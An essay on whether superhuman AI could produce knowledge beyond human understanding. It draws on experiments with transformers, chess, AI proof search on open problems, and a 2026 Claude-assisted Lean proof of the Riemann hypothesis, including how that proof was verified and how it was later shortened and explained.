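Yampolskiy's most direct comparison is with automata, simplified machines that theorists rank by what they can recognise. He suggests that people are to a superintelligence as a weaker automaton is to a stronger one. The weakest automata have a fixed number of states and no other memory. One with 50 states can't reliably check whether brackets match. It could read anywhere from 0 to 50 opening brackets, which makes 51 possible counts, so at least two counts must leave it in the same state, and it will treat them the same way from then on. A machine with an unlimited stack of memory can check brackets nested to any depth.

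A person with a pencil can keep a tally, though, and so can check brackets to any depth. With enough paper, they are a universal machine. Yampolskiy grants that people and superintelligent machines belong to the same class "given infinite time". A real AI also has finite memory, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton, the weakest kind, with an enormous number of states. In this comparison, people and AIs differ only in the size of their memory, but that may still be decisive in practice. Yampolskiy notes that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and contrasts this with a machine that holds a trillion.

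### Following every step of a million pages

Running a program by hand is not the same as understanding it, and Rees uses this against Deutsch. Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits* gives his example, the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a number c belongs to the set, start with 0, then repeatedly square the result and add c:

```
c = −1:   0, −1, 0, −1, 0, ...     stays small, so −1 is in the set
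c = 1:    0, 1, 2, 5, 26, ...      grows forever, so 1 is not
```

The Mandelbrot set is an endlessly intricate shape produced by applying one rule to every point of a plane. In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Martin Rees writes that people who know the equation of a circle can visualise the circle, but nobody could visualise this shape from its rule. He is right that computing a shape is different from grasping it, but the example does not show that the shape is beyond human understanding. In the 1980s, Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the whole set is connected, which no picture could have established.

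If an AI system wrote a million-page proof and a mathematician spent ten minutes checking each page, the check would take 83 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A reader who finished would have good reason to believe the theorem but might be unable to explain why it was true. Students often follow every step of a one-page proof without understanding it, so length is only part of the difficulty. The reader would understand the proof if they could say what each assumption was for, or adapt the argument to a related problem.

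People deal with long arguments by dividing them into chunks. Suppose every result in the proof follows from seven simpler ones, about as many as a person can keep in mind. Eight levels of such results could organise 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, pages. The reader could understand each level without rereading the ones below, provided the results were short to state and nothing else in their proofs was needed at higher levels.

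New concepts can make the chunks smaller. James Clerk Maxwell needed 20 equations for his theory of electromagnetism in 1865. Two decades later, Oliver Heaviside used vectors to write its core as four equations. An AI that produced a long proof could look for similar concepts and teach them to people. Researchers have already taught grandmasters concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Tutoring would still take time. At one new concept a day, a student could learn 10,000 in 27 years, but a million would take more than 2,700 years.

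Groups can understand more than individuals. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and their proof runs to more than 10,000 pages. Boudry and his co-authors suggest that the scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, although no single scientist does. It seems reasonable to say that a group understands a proof if its members can explain their own parts and know how the parts fit together. By that standard, a group whose members had each only checked 10,000 pages would have confirmed the theorem without understanding it.

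All these methods would fail on a proof in which every page depended on the details of most of the others. A million pages form about 500 billion pairs, and the proof could not be divided into chunks. Paper would not help much, because it stores the pages but doesn't let a reader consider more of them at once. An AI with a large enough working memory might grasp such a proof as a whole. Deutsch's remedy would be to enlarge the reader's memory, but nobody can do that yet.

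This is the most plausible way for human understanding to have a ceiling, though nobody knows whether any important truth requires such a proof. An AI that found one might not understand it either. In chess, some positions with seven pieces take more than 500 perfect moves to win, and even grandmasters cannot see the point of most of those moves. A computer found them by exhaustive search, which doesn't explain why they work. Some truths may have no illuminating explanation for either humans or AI to find.

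### What would count as evidence

Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove his theory wrong. Boudry and his co-authors challenge their opponents to show that no possible combination of aids would bring people closer to solving a supposed mystery. No one could show this, since Boudry and his co-authors themselves say the combinations are endless. A decisive observation is therefore unlikely, but some results would favour one side.

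The best evidence for a ceiling would be a discovery that one AI system could teach to other systems but not to people. The other systems would learn to solve new problems with it, while able people with good tutors would still be unable to do so after years of study and would have stopped improving. Slow but steady progress would instead suggest what Boudry and his co-authors call a soft limit, where each advance takes more effort than the last. They consider this more likely than an abrupt stop.

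Deutsch's view would gain support if people kept learning to explain and extend AI results that no one understood at first, especially if this took no longer as the systems grew stronger. An intelligible theory of how brains produce consciousness would refute McGinn's main example. Researchers could also test the role of working memory by limiting how much an AI system can consider at once. If the restricted system could still learn, chunk by chunk, everything an unrestricted one understood, a small working memory would be less of a barrier for people too.

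## Experiments on what trained models find and what people can learn from them

### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a neural network that predicts planetary orbits almost perfectly has learned the law of gravity or something narrower that gives the same orbits. Accurate predictions alone can't settle this, since Kepler could predict where Mars would be decades before Newton explained why.

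They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict every planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in systems outside its training data. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stayed still.

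The researchers then gave the network some extra training on a related task, which was to predict the force on each planet. A network that already worked with masses and distances should need few examples. It received 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and predicted the others poorly. With thousands of simulated systems as examples, the researchers ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on the network's answers. Five random samples gave five different formulas. Three of them are shown below Newton's:

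```
Newton:     F ∝ m₁·m₂ / r²
sample 2:   F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))
sample 4:   F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
sample 5:   F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))
```

A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples. The comparison favors the simple method, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit, so the network could hardly have learned the masses from the orbits. The network did, however, get two known forces from each test system as a hint. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

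A parallel experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn what they need for their task and little more. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions often contained errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real boards.

This matters for version 3 of the claim. An AI system may make excellent predictions using only a collection of shortcuts, and if nobody can say how it makes them, people may suspect a deep theory that is beyond them. The experiment doesn't show that larger systems have no theories. Vafa and colleagues did test three language models from 2025 on five solar systems. For each solar system, they gave the models 10 of the 450 values and didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but those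 models are now far out of date. Vafa and colleagues also cite an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its designers had built his laws of motion into its structure.

### Generators that look random

If one-way functions exist, there are short rules that no feasible learner can discover. Physicists and computer scientists at the University of Maryland have measured how well transformers learn weaker pseudorandom number generators, which programmers use for simulations but not for encryption.

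The simplest kind is the linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by m, the modulus. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it gives:

```
1     8     11    10    5     12    15    14    9     ...
0001  1000  1011  1010  0101  1100  1111  1110  1001  ...
```

The numbers look jumbled, but in binary the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four steps and the last three every eight.

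Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained networks on sequences with many values of a and c, then tested them on held-out values. When the modulus m was fixed, the networks learned to predict generators with m as large as 2³². When the modulus was also new to them, they succeeded for m up to 2¹⁶ and needed at least three layers.

For m = 2,048 a single layer was enough, and the researchers worked out its method. The network looks back 2, 4, 8 or more steps, copies the binary digits that must repeat, and predicts the other digits from the simpler pattern that remains. Its accuracy therefore jumps at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers, and so on. People could fully understand what this network found, though it helped that mathematicians already knew about the repeating digits.

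Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, moved on to permuted congruential generators. These run a linear generator in secret and output only a scrambled part of each number. One of them is the default in NumPy, a widely used software library. The networks had to see about ½√m numbers before they could predict the next one with 90% accuracy:

| Modulus m | Numbers needed |
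|---|---|
| 2¹⁴ | 64 |
| 2¹⁶ | 128 |
| 2²² | 1,024 |
| 2¹²⁸ (NumPy's default) | 9 × 10¹⁸, if the trend continued |

Every two bits added to the modulus double the amount of data needed, so the amount grows exponentially with the length of the hidden number. For plain linear generators it grows more slowly, as the fourth root of m. Training also became harder as the modulus grew. At m = 2²⁰, a network trained from scratch was still only 4% accurate after 75,000 steps, while one that had first learned a smaller modulus did well.

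After 128 numbers, larger networks could reach the accuracy that smaller ones reached after 256. This is a clear case of version 1, in which the stronger system reaches the same result sooner.

Tao and Barkeshli describe a 2020 attack that recovers the hidden state of NumPy's generator from 64 outputs, using at most 20,000 processor-hours, so the trend doesn't prove that the generator is safe from a better method. The attackers knew the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling rule, whereas the networks had to discover the rule from examples, and knowing the program made far more difference than the size of any network in the study.

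A network's size doesn't stop it from representing such rules, but learning them from a generator's outputs is hard. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) proves that a transformer can be constructed to reproduce linear generators or the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. The largest network in the Maryland study of scrambled generators had only about 50 million parameters, and the study left cryptographically secure generators for future work. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a much larger system could break a real cipher.

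### Trials on open problems

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that when AI is used in mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not." A few trials have reported both.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs, scores what the programs construct, and modifies the best ones to make the next generation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a tool for problems where one can measure how good a construction is, such as how tightly some points fit together, and not as a general problem solver. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that, across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought that an expert could have obtained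 any one of the results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each.

AlphaProof Nexus, also from Google DeepMind, produces Lean proofs and so can attempt a wider range of problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe how it works:

1. A language model drafts a proof with some steps left blank.
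2. Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the draft.
3. AlphaProof, an older system for olympiad-level problems, tries to fill the blanks.
4. A cheaper language model ranks the drafts, and the better ones are more likely to be the starting point for new attempts.

In May 2026 they reported 9 successes on 353 formal statements of problems collected by or from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and proofs of 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each Erdős success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the 344 failures. In the failed attempts they examined, the system often moved the entire difficulty into one unproved step or relied on "known" theorems that don't exist, both of which Lean rejects.

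In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) re-examined the nine successes. Bloom runs the online database of Erdős problems. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of these unambiguously resolved and two still open.

Other counts need the same care. In one project, people used AI to screen 700 conjectures listed as open in Bloom's database and got 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 solutions were already in the literature and nobody had confirmed that all 700 conjectures were open. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports Lean proofs of seven theorems on four Erdős problems, but its system worked from two papers that already contained the arguments.

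Soon afterwards, Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave ordinary language models a few simple tools and the same 492 conjectures that Nexus had attempted. The best model resolved more than three times as many as Nexus had.

| Trial | Problems | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 492 OEIS conjectures | 44 | 9% |
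| Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026, $50 each | the same 492 | 147 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026, $200 each | 100 of the 492, chosen at random | 44 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, $300 each | 68 hard Erdős conjectures | 2 | 3% |

Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult made no difference to the share of OEIS conjectures they settled, but each tenfold increase in spending raised it by about ten percentage points. If that trend continued, raising the share from 44% to 64% would cost up to $20,000 per conjecture. Adamczewski warns that most of these conjectures have probably received little attention. One prolific mathematician proposed 37% of them, and for almost half, the encyclopedia lists no references on the sequence. A machine's success on a conjecture that hardly anyone has tried is almost no evidence about what people could have done.

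For the September trial, Bloom picked conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, and four other models resolved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000, Astra resolved five. It succeeded on one conjecture in all six attempts and on another in all four attempts. But Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts on 56 of the others, and none succeeded.

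Only the newest of the five models resolved anything, so this result may soon be out of date too. New systems also keep working through the same collections of formal statements. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight more, two of which were corrected first.

None of these trials gave people the same problems and a comparable budget, so they can't show that lesser systems would have failed. A follow-up by Tsoukalas and colleagues on the nine Erdős statements comes closest. A basic version of their system, without AlphaProof or the ranking of drafts, solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. When they replaced its language model with smaller ones, it solved none. That is a large difference in ability, but to support version 2, they would have to show that the smaller models would also fail with any realistic budget. A few months of progress in ordinary language models had already made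 the elaborate design unnecessary for most of the OEIS conjectures that anyone had resolved.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find out whether it had learned anything that top players didn't know and whether those players could learn it.

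1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.
2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with those it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity inside the network that distinguished them. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.
3. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and tested it on other positions of the same kind. They kept only concepts that it could learn.
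4. They discarded concepts that they could reconstruct from human games as well as from AlphaZero's.

In one example, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where they were attacking, but AlphaZero moves its queen and regroups on the other side.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and were tested again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the second test than in the first. Their comments also suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves, which matters because a player could learn to copy a move without knowing its purpose.

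Four people is a small sample, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. The researchers had a better check for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved significantly less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The study is good evidence against the idea that whatever a superhuman system knows must be beyond people. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because step 3 removed 97.6% of the candidates and step 4 removed 27.1% of the rest. Many of the rejected candidates may have been familiar ideas or applied to only one position, but the filtering also removed any concept that was too hard for the weaker network. To test version 3, researchers would instead look for concepts that the weaker network learned and the grandmasters did not, and then see whether better teaching made a difference.

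### Mathematicians reading machine output

Mathematicians have also learned from AI output that nobody designed to teach them. In October 2025 Jordan Ellenberg and four colleagues were studying the ways to shuffle a deck of cards. Any shuffle can be reached by swapping cards, and the shuffles that lie between two others form a network. The mathematicians had AlphaEvolve search overnight for networks that scored as high as possible on one measure of complexity.

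AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code. Quanta Magazine reports that Ellenberg noticed the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. Studying those cases, the group found that the networks formed enormous hypercubes, which are higher-dimensional versions of the cube. Mathematicians had worked with these networks for 50 years without noticing this. AlphaEvolve found the examples, and the people who read its code came up with the concept that explained them.

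Something similar happened with the oldest problem that GPT-6 Astra solved, which Erdős posed in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. Its proof used a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom still say that none of Astra's five solutions has been properly "digested", although Lean has checked them all.

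Sometimes the machine's proof is easier to learn from. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues asked a Google system to prove a simple case of a conjecture in geometry. They could follow the proof line by line, and it showed them how a much more general argument should go.

People chose to report these successes after the event, so we don't know how many attempts there were in total, which is the same problem Terence Tao complained about. Researchers could fix this by selecting AI-made proofs in advance, then recording how long specialists take to explain each one and apply its ideas to a new problem, and which proofs they fail to explain or apply. Astra's five solutions would be a good place to start.

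## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, and at the time nobody understood it, including Alpöge. It is a much bigger result than Astra's five solutions, and no result so far comes closer to showing that an AI system could reach mathematics that lesser systems cannot follow.

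### What the hypothesis states

There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), predicts 455,055,615, which is too many by 3,104. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can ever become. If P(x) is the number of primes up to x, the hypothesis is equivalent to:

```
|P(x) − li(x)|  <  √x · log x / (8 × 3.14159...)     for every x from 2,657 upwards
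```

At ten billion the formula allows an error of about 92,000, so the real error is well inside it.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which he obtained by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... to complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all of these other zeros on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. Each of them adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to x. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like x^0.6 instead of √x. For primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, that would mean an error of roughly 10⁶⁰ instead of 10⁵⁰.

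Alpöge also proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over narrower sets of primes, such as those ending in 7. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". The conclusions of all these results are now proved.

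### Who supplied which idea

As a student, Alpöge secretly planned to work on the problem decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might need by then. He says he came up with most of the approach, and Claude did most of the final part of the work.

His model was an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov builds a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so more repeats at each solution give a tighter limit on the number of solutions. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and the zero at each solution is repeated ten times, there are at most 100 solutions.

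Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing ten times, because the test for repeated zeros is to differentiate, and a number such as 7 can't be differentiated. In October 2026 Alpöge and Claude worked on a simplified setting where they could get round this by combining two quite different ideas, one of them new. Alpöge had also recognised Stepanov's argument, without the repeated zeros, in a proof that OpenAI had published. He then steered the work towards a similar situation in the theory of automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry. There they looked at theta lifts, a standard tool for turning an automorphic form on one group of symmetries into a form on another. Each lift in a chain could serve as one repeated zero.

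Alpöge writes that from this point "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which McBurnett (2026) also quotes in *After the heroes*. Alpöge credits Claude with tens of steps that amazed him but describes only one, the length of the chain. Claude suggested chaining about √x lifts to control the primes up to x.

The reason this length works is visible in Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Let R be the amount, suitably scaled, by which a weighted count of certain primes up to x exceeds its expected value. The proof builds a determinant from a chain of m lifts and limits its size from both sides. An excess of primes would make the determinant smaller, and each lift in the chain adds to the effect. But the determinant can't be too small, for much the same reason that a whole number other than 0 can't be closer to 0 than 1 is. Ignoring a small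 difference between two dimensions, the two limits combine to give:

```
A − 3L  ≤  A − m·R + L + 2I
     R  ≤  (4L + 2I) / m
```

A is a normalising term that cancels, and L and I are errors that stay small. Liu uses the chain length that Claude suggested, setting m to √x rounded up to a power of two, so for x = 1,000,000 the chain has 1,024 lifts. Dividing by m therefore limits the excess to about 1/√x, which is the source of the 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis. A zero with real part 0.6 would at some point raise the excess to about 1/x^0.4, which is larger, so no such zero can exist.

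Alpöge admits that he had mastered little of the rest. He has little experience with the kind of automorphic forms the proof needs, and he says parts of his account paraphrase a summary by Claude that might make no sense. His account is the only one, and he wrote it within days of the event, so the division of credit is uncertain in detail, but this was clearly a long collaboration with an expert. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work and the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

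The proof was completed late on Sunday 15 November. Five days later Alpöge released it as 175,187 files of Lean code with a four-page note and no paper.

### A day of checking

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four tests for such releases eight days earlier. On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof passed all of them:

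1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had used the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which specialists had written and examined years before.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

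The fourth test ran on an exported copy of the bare proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work on his university's servers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the final theorems depend on and found no errors. The theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

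People still had to do the first test themselves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 24 lines that a person must read to know what the code proves, including the list of axioms. In words, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is:

```
if    ζ(s) = 0
and   s is none of −2, −4, −6, ...
and   s ≠ 1
then  s has real part 1/2
```

The third line excludes 1, which an early draft of the statement did not do. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's definition happens to make this one about −0.977 there. If that value had been 0, the draft would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed this risk long before anyone had a proof.

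Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested the meaning in another way, according to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*. He linked the theorem to statements about ordinary arithmetic that are equivalent to the hypothesis and do not mention zeros at all. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, sets a limit on the sum of a number's divisors. For 12 it is a close call:

```
sum of divisors:   1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12           = 28
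H:                 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/12       = 3.103
limit:             H + e^H · log H = 3.10 + 25.22   = 28.32
```

The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when no whole number breaks its limit. A teenager can understand that statement and check it for any particular number without being able to follow a page of the proof.

Some readers worried about the code between the axioms and the final theorem. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines one such worry, about a condition that is always true, using a separate build of the archive and an audit of its dependencies. Such a condition could be a cheat in the final statement, but in the middle of a proof it can only be useless, because the kernel still requires every later step to follow from the earlier ones.

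### From 17 million lines to 113,000

Early reports gave the proof's length as more than 250,000 pages. That figure came from Alpöge, who said three days after the release that it was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length at about 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it "is unnecessary in the end".

He was soon proved right. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewrite that proves the same five theorems. It has a compact edition and a longer one for human readers. By the next day Rubinstein had run the compact edition through six kernels, which took five hours, and all six accepted it.

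The published line counts are easy to misread, because some of them include comments and blank lines and others seem to leave them out.

| Edition | All lines | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | about 17.4 million | no count published |
| Readable edition, 25 November | about 478,000 | about 300,000 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 112,827 | about 76,000 |

Counting all lines, the compact edition is about 154 times shorter than the original, and the readable edition is about 36 times shorter. The figures 17.4 million and 76,000 count different things, so their ratio, 229, is not a valid comparison. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, calls the readable edition 29 times shorter because he compares it with a 13.7-million-line version that volunteers had already trimmed.

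Dehaye also reports that progress then stalled. By the morning of 27 November the volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, but it had grown slightly, from 477,927 lines to 480,238. The number of declarations that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. He thinks that small edits can no longer help much and that shortening the proof further will take a new mathematical idea. Two days is a short time to judge a stall by, but his explanation is plausible. An AI can delete thousands of duplicated lemmas without understanding the argument any better, but it has to understand what a whole part of the argument is for in order to replace it.

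Alpöge had predicted that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately". The first large reduction took five days, and the written versions show that it shortened the code far more than it simplified the mathematics.

### Written versions for people

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and covered only the original Riemann hypothesis. The guide proves that the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, so a reader who wants to be certain of them still has to rely on Lean.

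On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz posted a much more compact treatment, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). It derives the hypothesis from an estimate for a weighted sum over certain primes, and needs that estimate only when x is a fourth power (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Holtz restates what remains to be shown in a tidier form, on a single space. Her paper shows why the arithmetic bound would be enough, but does not derive the bound itself, which is the step that uses the chain of lifts.

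Liu's version, from the end of November, is the most complete. It proves the generalised hypothesis in almost 700 pages, follows the order of Sernau's rewriting, and relies on published mathematics rather than the Lean code. Liu used Codex and Claude to help with drafting, reasoning and checking references. The proof has six parts, and the introduction explains in about two pages what each contributes. Part III, for example, supplies the upper bound on the determinant, and Part V supplies the lower bound.

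Specialists have also begun to teach the argument. On 1 December Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Fukui mentions a proposal by the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman for a large open collaboration to write a proof that people can read.

The range of mathematics involved makes this hard. The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure that range with Claude's help. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he sorts about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigns each step of five Lean proofs to one of those fields. The steps of the Riemann proof are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps join different fields. Both figures are higher than for any of the other four proofs, which include one of Fermat's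 Last Theorem.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did all the sorting, based on the names of files and results. The sorting was even cruder for two of the other proofs, including Fermat's. A bloated proof may also use fields it does not need. But specialists have the same impression. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that, so most readers will need help with parts of Liu's 700 pages.

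### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

McBurnett quotes Buzzard, who told The Register on 24 November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard had written the tests that the proof passed, so he wasn't casting doubt on the result.

A stronger objection came from the Association for Human Mathematics, whose *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities published their certification about three hours later. The complaint about certainty now has little force, because nobody can be fully certain of any long proof, and few human proofs have been checked so thoroughly. The complaint about understanding and responsibility was true, and may stay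 true for some time.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede question whether Alpöge and Claude have a proof. They hold that a proof has to be something mathematicians can grasp and share. They argue that proofs have a special standing because a reader can in principle work through one alone and come to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean verified it is relying on a kind of testimony.

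The argument is more convincing about what the proof lacks than about whether to call it a proof. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check without taking Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for it, though they have to trust programs they probably haven't read. Mathematicians also relied on testimony long before 2026. Fukui points out that no referee ever read the whole classification of the finite simple groups. The hypothesis is still true under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, and people still know that it is. Anyone who adopts the definition would have to say that mathematicians know this without yet having proved it, which is an awkward use of "proved."

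The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of its Millennium Prize Problems, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis as the most classical and compelling of them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute regards formal verification as insufficient on its own, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute's rules require publication in a recognised outlet followed by a two-year wait, so it can't pay anyone before December 2028.

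Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who uses Lean as an amateur, thinks the waiting period dates from a time when nobody could check correctness directly. He agrees that there is still an "understanding debt", as he calls it, because he thinks a method can be applied to the next problem only if somebody understands it. That is already doubtful. On 29 November Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released preprints that extend the method to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems. Their arguments differ considerably, although both use the same determinant strategy. Liu, at least, works closely with AI models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much an extension like this relied on a person's understanding and how much on a machine's, and the same may be true of most new mathematics from now on.

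In a lecture given before the proof appeared, and quoted by McBurnett, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis has only a first proof, and the work of digesting it remains.

### Whether people could have found it

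Version 2 of the claim requires that no lesser system could have found the proof within any realistic budget. The history seems to support this. People had tried for 167 years. Alessandro Masullo spent over a decade on a 940-page draft, written without AI. Torres records that Ravi Vakil posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and that within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. According to Zador, Tao had said in October that he expected people and AI together to make further progress around 2050. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035, judging by a remark of Yudkowsky's in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

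But all of these forecasts predicted that the solution would come later, not that it was impossible. Nobody has proved a lower bound on the work needed to find this proof, and the hierarchy theorem can't supply one for a single conjecture. The record also has no clean comparison between a stronger system and a weaker one, because the system that succeeded included Alpöge, who supplied the plan. Separating his contribution from Claude's would require knowing how far he would have got with an older model, or with several colleagues who knew automorphic forms well, and whether Claude could find the proof from a bare statement of the problem, without having seen the solution.

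The available evidence suggests that mathematicians had lacked the ideas for a proof, not the computing power. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in the proof. It connected existing tools from many fields, which is easier for an AI that has absorbed the literature of every field. A large enough team of specialists might have made the same connections, but no such team had a reason to chain √x theta lifts. Once the idea was public, others extended it in nine days. The proof is strong evidence for version 1, with a lead of possibly decades, and weak evidence for version 2.

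### Whether people can come to understand it

Version 3 is wrong about checking, because programs far simpler than Claude confirmed every step of the proof within a day on ordinary university servers.

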